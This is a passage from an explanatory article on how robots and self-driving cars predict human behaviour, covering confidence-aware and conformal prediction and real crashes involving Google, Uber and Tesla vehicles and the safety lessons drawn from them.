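A low β suggests that something is wrong with the model, but not what. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can't distinguish a missing goal from a mistaken assumption about how people choose actions. In a merge, for example, a robot car that detected a distracted driver could wait for them to pass, but one that detects only that its model has failed must also allow for sudden braking, swerving and acceleration.

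In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot among up to five people. The robot infers each person's goal and β together, then simulates 8,192 possible futures in parallel on a graphics processor. Predicting one person's movements takes about 8 milliseconds, 300 times faster than a simple version on an ordinary processor. But in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, the predictions for several people filled most of the free space, which made the robot too cautious.

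The researchers dealt with this by ruling out fast movement for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This freed up space, but it adds another assumption, which fails when someone sets off suddenly. The robot also had near misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. People often adjusted their movements to the robot, which the model did not account for. Faster computation lets the robot detect unexpected behaviour sooner, but it doesn't give the model a way to explain that behaviour.

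### People who change partway

A settled belief about β is as slow to change as a settled belief about attention. The robot car in the earlier example considers only β = 3 and β = 0. If it sees the driver yield 20 times in a row, the driver would then have to continue six times before β = 0 became the more likely value.

Fisac and colleagues let β change between observations so that older evidence counts for less, the same remedy already described for attention. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) instead bases confidence only on a recent window of time steps.

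Old evidence can still be useful after a person changes their mind. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) simulates a person who starts cooking one of 30 recipes and may switch to another partway, giving 870 possible pairs. Berries fetched for a smoothie are still useful if the person decides to make a parfait, so the robot tracks up to three sets of past actions, each consistent with a single recipe. If the latest action doesn't fit any of these sets, the robot infers that the person has changed their mind. It then searches for earlier actions that fit the latest action, first dropping those that few recipes share.

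The researchers compared this robot with one that used a Bayesian filter, which allows for changing goals but relies on a short history of actions. When the simulated person switched recipes, the new robot stopped making wrong guesses sooner than the other one. The researchers also tried both methods on a real robot. One researcher played the cook and switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The new method quickly detected the switch when the cook put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, but the Bayesian filter had trouble updating until the final step.

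This was only one demonstration, and better detection may not explain the whole difference. The new robot also chose actions that would lead the person to reveal their goal, while the filter relied on passive observation. The method needs a complete list of goals and takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action. It also detects changes by finding contradictions, which are rare in driving. Even an attentive driver sometimes holds their speed, so a robot car has to judge how surprising the behaviour is.

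### Conformal prediction and other guarantees

*Conformal prediction* sets a robot's safety margin from its past prediction errors, without a theory of why people act as they do. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, cites work that uses it for planning around moving obstacles. Suppose engineers record 99 merges and measure how far each driver was from their predicted position after two seconds. They use the 95th smallest error as the margin. In the next merge, the error has at least a 95% chance of falling within that margin, even if the prediction model is poor, although a poor model produces a wider margin.

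This works because, if the next merge is like the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. With n recordings and an allowed failure rate of δ, the margin is the recorded error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Matching the 0.625% per-step limit in Tian and colleagues' chance constraint would require at least 159 recordings, and with exactly 159, the margin would be the largest recorded error.

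The guarantee assumes that the recorded merges and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. Merges recorded in one city may not be exchangeable with merges in another. The robot car can also break the assumption if a narrower margin leads it to merge closer to other drivers, who may then react differently from those in the recordings.

The 95% is also an average over merges. If 2% of drivers are distracted, the margin could fail for every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. The confidence-aware methods do respond to the particular driver, but their probabilities are correct only if that driver behaves like the human model at some value of β on the robot's list.

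Another approach is to use the human model only to rule out very unlikely actions, then guard against all the rest. Bajcsy's thesis develops this idea for pedestrians. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework* (2019) describes a robot that expects a person to walk to one of two goals, but the person walks straight between them. Its reachability-based predictions are more robust to this kind of error than a full probability distribution. The robot no longer needs exact probabilities for the remaining actions, but it is unprotected if the person does something the model has ruled out.

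It is hard to decide which actions to rule out because the dangerous ones are usually rare. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, a Caltech thesis, shows that widely used models of uncertainty can be highly inaccurate for rare events. It proposes contracts that give each road user loose responsibilities, so that safety depends on everyone meeting them instead of on precise predictions. For the merge, the contract would have to specify how late a driver may brake, and the guarantee would not cover a driver who braked later than that because they were looking at a phone.

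## Accidents in which a vehicle expected the wrong thing of a person

Nearly all the collisions described so far happened in simulators. Automated vehicles have also crashed on public roads because people did not do what the vehicles' designers relied on them to do. These people included some outside the vehicle, such as a driver who was supposed to yield, and some in the driver's seat, who were supposed to watch the road and take over.

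### A bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars was preparing to turn right on El Camino Real, a wide road in Mountain View, California. Google's project, now called Waymo, describes the accident in *Scenes from the streets* (2016). The car had moved over to the kerb to let traffic pass on its left, a behaviour that engineers had added only weeks earlier. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path, so it stopped and let some vehicles go by. It then began angling back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 miles per hour and hit the side of a bus passing at 15. The car had detected the bus but predicted that the bus would yield, because the car was ahead of it.

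This is almost the same merge as in the earlier examples, with a bus behind instead of a car. The test driver had watched the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop, so human supervision provided no independent check. Waymo guesses that the bus driver expected the car to stay put, though the bus driver may simply not have noticed it moving. If Waymo is right, each side counted on the other to wait, like the two level-2 drivers who collide in Tian and colleagues' simulations.

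Engineers replayed the incident and thousands of variations in a simulator, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. With the earlier payoffs for the merge, the robot car should go only if the probability that the other driver yields is above 11/12, or about 92%. Suppose car drivers yield 95% of the time and bus drivers 80%. The robot car should then go in front of a car but wait for a bus.

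The change affects what the car expects before it sees how a particular bus behaves. It doesn't explain why the car kept moving once the bus failed to slow. A car at 2 miles per hour can stop in well under a metre, and a bus already drawing alongside is clearly not yielding. Waymo doesn't say whether the car revised its prediction as the bus approached.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The vehicle was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows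 how the software then interpreted her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
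| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere, but only from their measured velocity, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

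The system never classified this woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her past positions and started tracking her afresh. The failure was therefore partly one of perception, but the wrong label had such serious consequences because the system relied on it to predict her path. Extending her recorded movement would probably have shown her heading into the vehicle's lane.

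A missing goal need not cause an accident if the robot detects that its predictions are failing. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter, for example, lowered its confidence in its model when people walked somewhere the model hadn't predicted. Uber's software couldn't do the same because it erased the object history it needed to check its earlier predictions.

Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to look out for them. The software's designers left it to the human supervisor to respond to people crossing there.

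Even after 20 months, and with a second-by-second record of the woman's movements, the NTSB could not establish whether she crossed when she did because of an error of perception or a mistaken belief about the vehicle. She may not have seen it, may have misjudged its speed or may have assumed that it would brake. A blood test found a high level of methamphetamine, which can impair both perception and judgement.

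### Waiting for the operator

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the vehicle hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, but it did not brake hard. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the software to hold back for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the vehicle did not alert the operator when the pause began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the vehicle would only sound an alert and slow gradually.

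This design assumed that the operator was watching. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the vehicle was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the pedestrian, and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

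The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing cause. Uber already had evidence that its assumption was unsafe, because its own checks of in-car video had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Those checks were infrequent, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each vehicle from two to one.

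Research cited by the NTSB suggests that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails. An operator's attention therefore depends partly on the system that relies on it. A designer who measures operators' alertness with an early, unreliable version may overestimate how alert they will be with a more reliable one.

The vehicle, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, which can act as a simple safety monitor. Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with this braking on. The vehicle avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard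 Volvo also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber changed both its model of pedestrians and its reliance on the operator. The new software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point, and it kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of an impact. Uber also left Volvo's system on. It put a second person back in each vehicle and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds.

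In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and stopped the car in time. The software had both better classification and the new goal, so the simulation doesn't show which of them would have saved her.

### Autopilot and the drivers who supervised it

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and adjusts its speed to traffic, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 13 of those 211 crashes were fatal.

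Investigators had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. Analysts who study a video after a crash know where to look, so they may overestimate how obvious a hazard was, but hindsight can hardly account for the 19 crashes in which drivers had ten seconds to see it.

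The drivers had also met Tesla's requirements for showing engagement, so a driver who was not ready to act could pass the system's attention test.

Drivers could also be wrong about the car. In another 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA analysed 55 of these in detail and found that 43 happened within five seconds of the driver overriding the steering. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off, whereas the other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused when the driver steered and then resumed. NHTSA thought Autopilot's behaviour could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system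 and what it could do.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every US model equipped with Autopilot, about two million cars, and sent out a software update meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which features were on. According to the trade site Teslarati, the update also suspended drivers from using automatic steering if they repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility for driving.

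Four months later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and raises concerns about crashes and preliminary tests involving updated cars. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026, almost 99% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether their drivers pay more attention.

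### How a car estimates its own driver's attention

A robot car can infer another driver's attention from how that driver's car moves. This works poorly for its own driver, because the automation produces most of the movement. Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, point out that a car can't judge its driver's state from its speed while cruise control is setting that speed. As cars automate more of the driving, they have to rely more on signals from the driver's body.

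Cameras can track a driver's gaze, blinking, facial expression and how much of the time the eyes are closed. Sensors in the steering wheel or seat can measure grip, posture or heart rate. Systems use these signals to estimate states such as drowsiness, mental workload and distraction. The studies that Halin and colleagues reviewed divide distraction into manual, visual, auditory and cognitive forms. A camera can detect visual distraction fairly directly, because the driver looks away from the road. The driver-assistance software OpenPilot, for example, uses a camera to check whether the driver is looking ahead.

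Cognitive distraction is harder to detect than visual distraction. A gaze camera would have caught the operator in Tempe, but it might miss a daydreaming driver. The researcher Missy Cummings told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away". She found that many drivers rely too much on a system once it takes over the steering, and stop paying attention.

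Physiological signals might help, but they differ between people. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) used a wristband to record the heart rate, skin temperature, skin conductance and movement of four men supervising a partly automated car on public highways. They converted each 30-second stretch of these signals into images and trained neural networks to sort them into four levels of awareness. Models trained on one driver were right 93% of the time on average, while models trained on several drivers were right 54% of the time. Always guessing a driver's most common level would have been right about a third of the time.

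The 93% figure is probably too high. A new 30-second stretch began every three seconds, so neighbouring stretches shared 90% of their data, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing. A model could therefore do well by recognising stretches almost identical to ones in its training data. The method would also need labelled data from each new driver. Thirty seconds is also a long time compared with the Autopilot crashes, where more than four-fifths of the hazards were visible for less than ten seconds. If a driver was alert for 25 seconds and then picked up a phone, the model might still classify the driver as alert.

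A better estimate of the operator's attention helps only if the car acts on it. Uber's vehicle had a camera pointed at the operator, but its emergency rule allowed her one second to respond wherever she was looking. A planner that treated her attention as a hidden variable could have shortened that wait, or slowed the car, once she had looked at her phone for several seconds.

### Crashes without a rate

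The crashes show that wrong expectations about people cause harm on real roads, but they aren't enough to estimate how often. NHTSA's set of frontal crashes leaves out drivers who looked up in time, so the share of inattentive drivers in it is a poor estimate of the share among all drivers. The count of crashes is also incomplete, because Tesla mostly receives crash data from its cars when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police.

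Uber's vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if the trips were independent and alike, one fatal crash in that many trips would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in two million. But the software kept changing, and people examine this route's record because someone died on it.

Less serious crashes are more numerous but harder to interpret. Apart from the fatal crash, Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. Some of those drivers may have wrongly expected the test vehicle to keep moving rather than brake. Others may have been following too closely, and the totals don't show how many drivers did each.

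Public accounts also seldom include what the planner assumed about people. The Tempe report is unusually informative because Uber gave investigators a large set of data, but it still describes rules and goals, not the probabilities behind them. Waymo explains its car's prediction about the bus in one sentence. Other companies can disclose even less. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model Y left an interstate highway in Missouri, and that Tesla's filing confirms its driver assistance was on but contains redactions.

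The same problem arises with robotaxis, which have no driver to supervise them. In November 2026, CBT News reported that NHTSA had opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations involving school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025. A robotaxi might break the rules around a school bus because it doesn't recognise the bus's signals, because it applies the wrong rule, or because it expects the children to stay on the pavement. Each of these causes would need a different repair, and a list of violations doesn't show which one was responsible.
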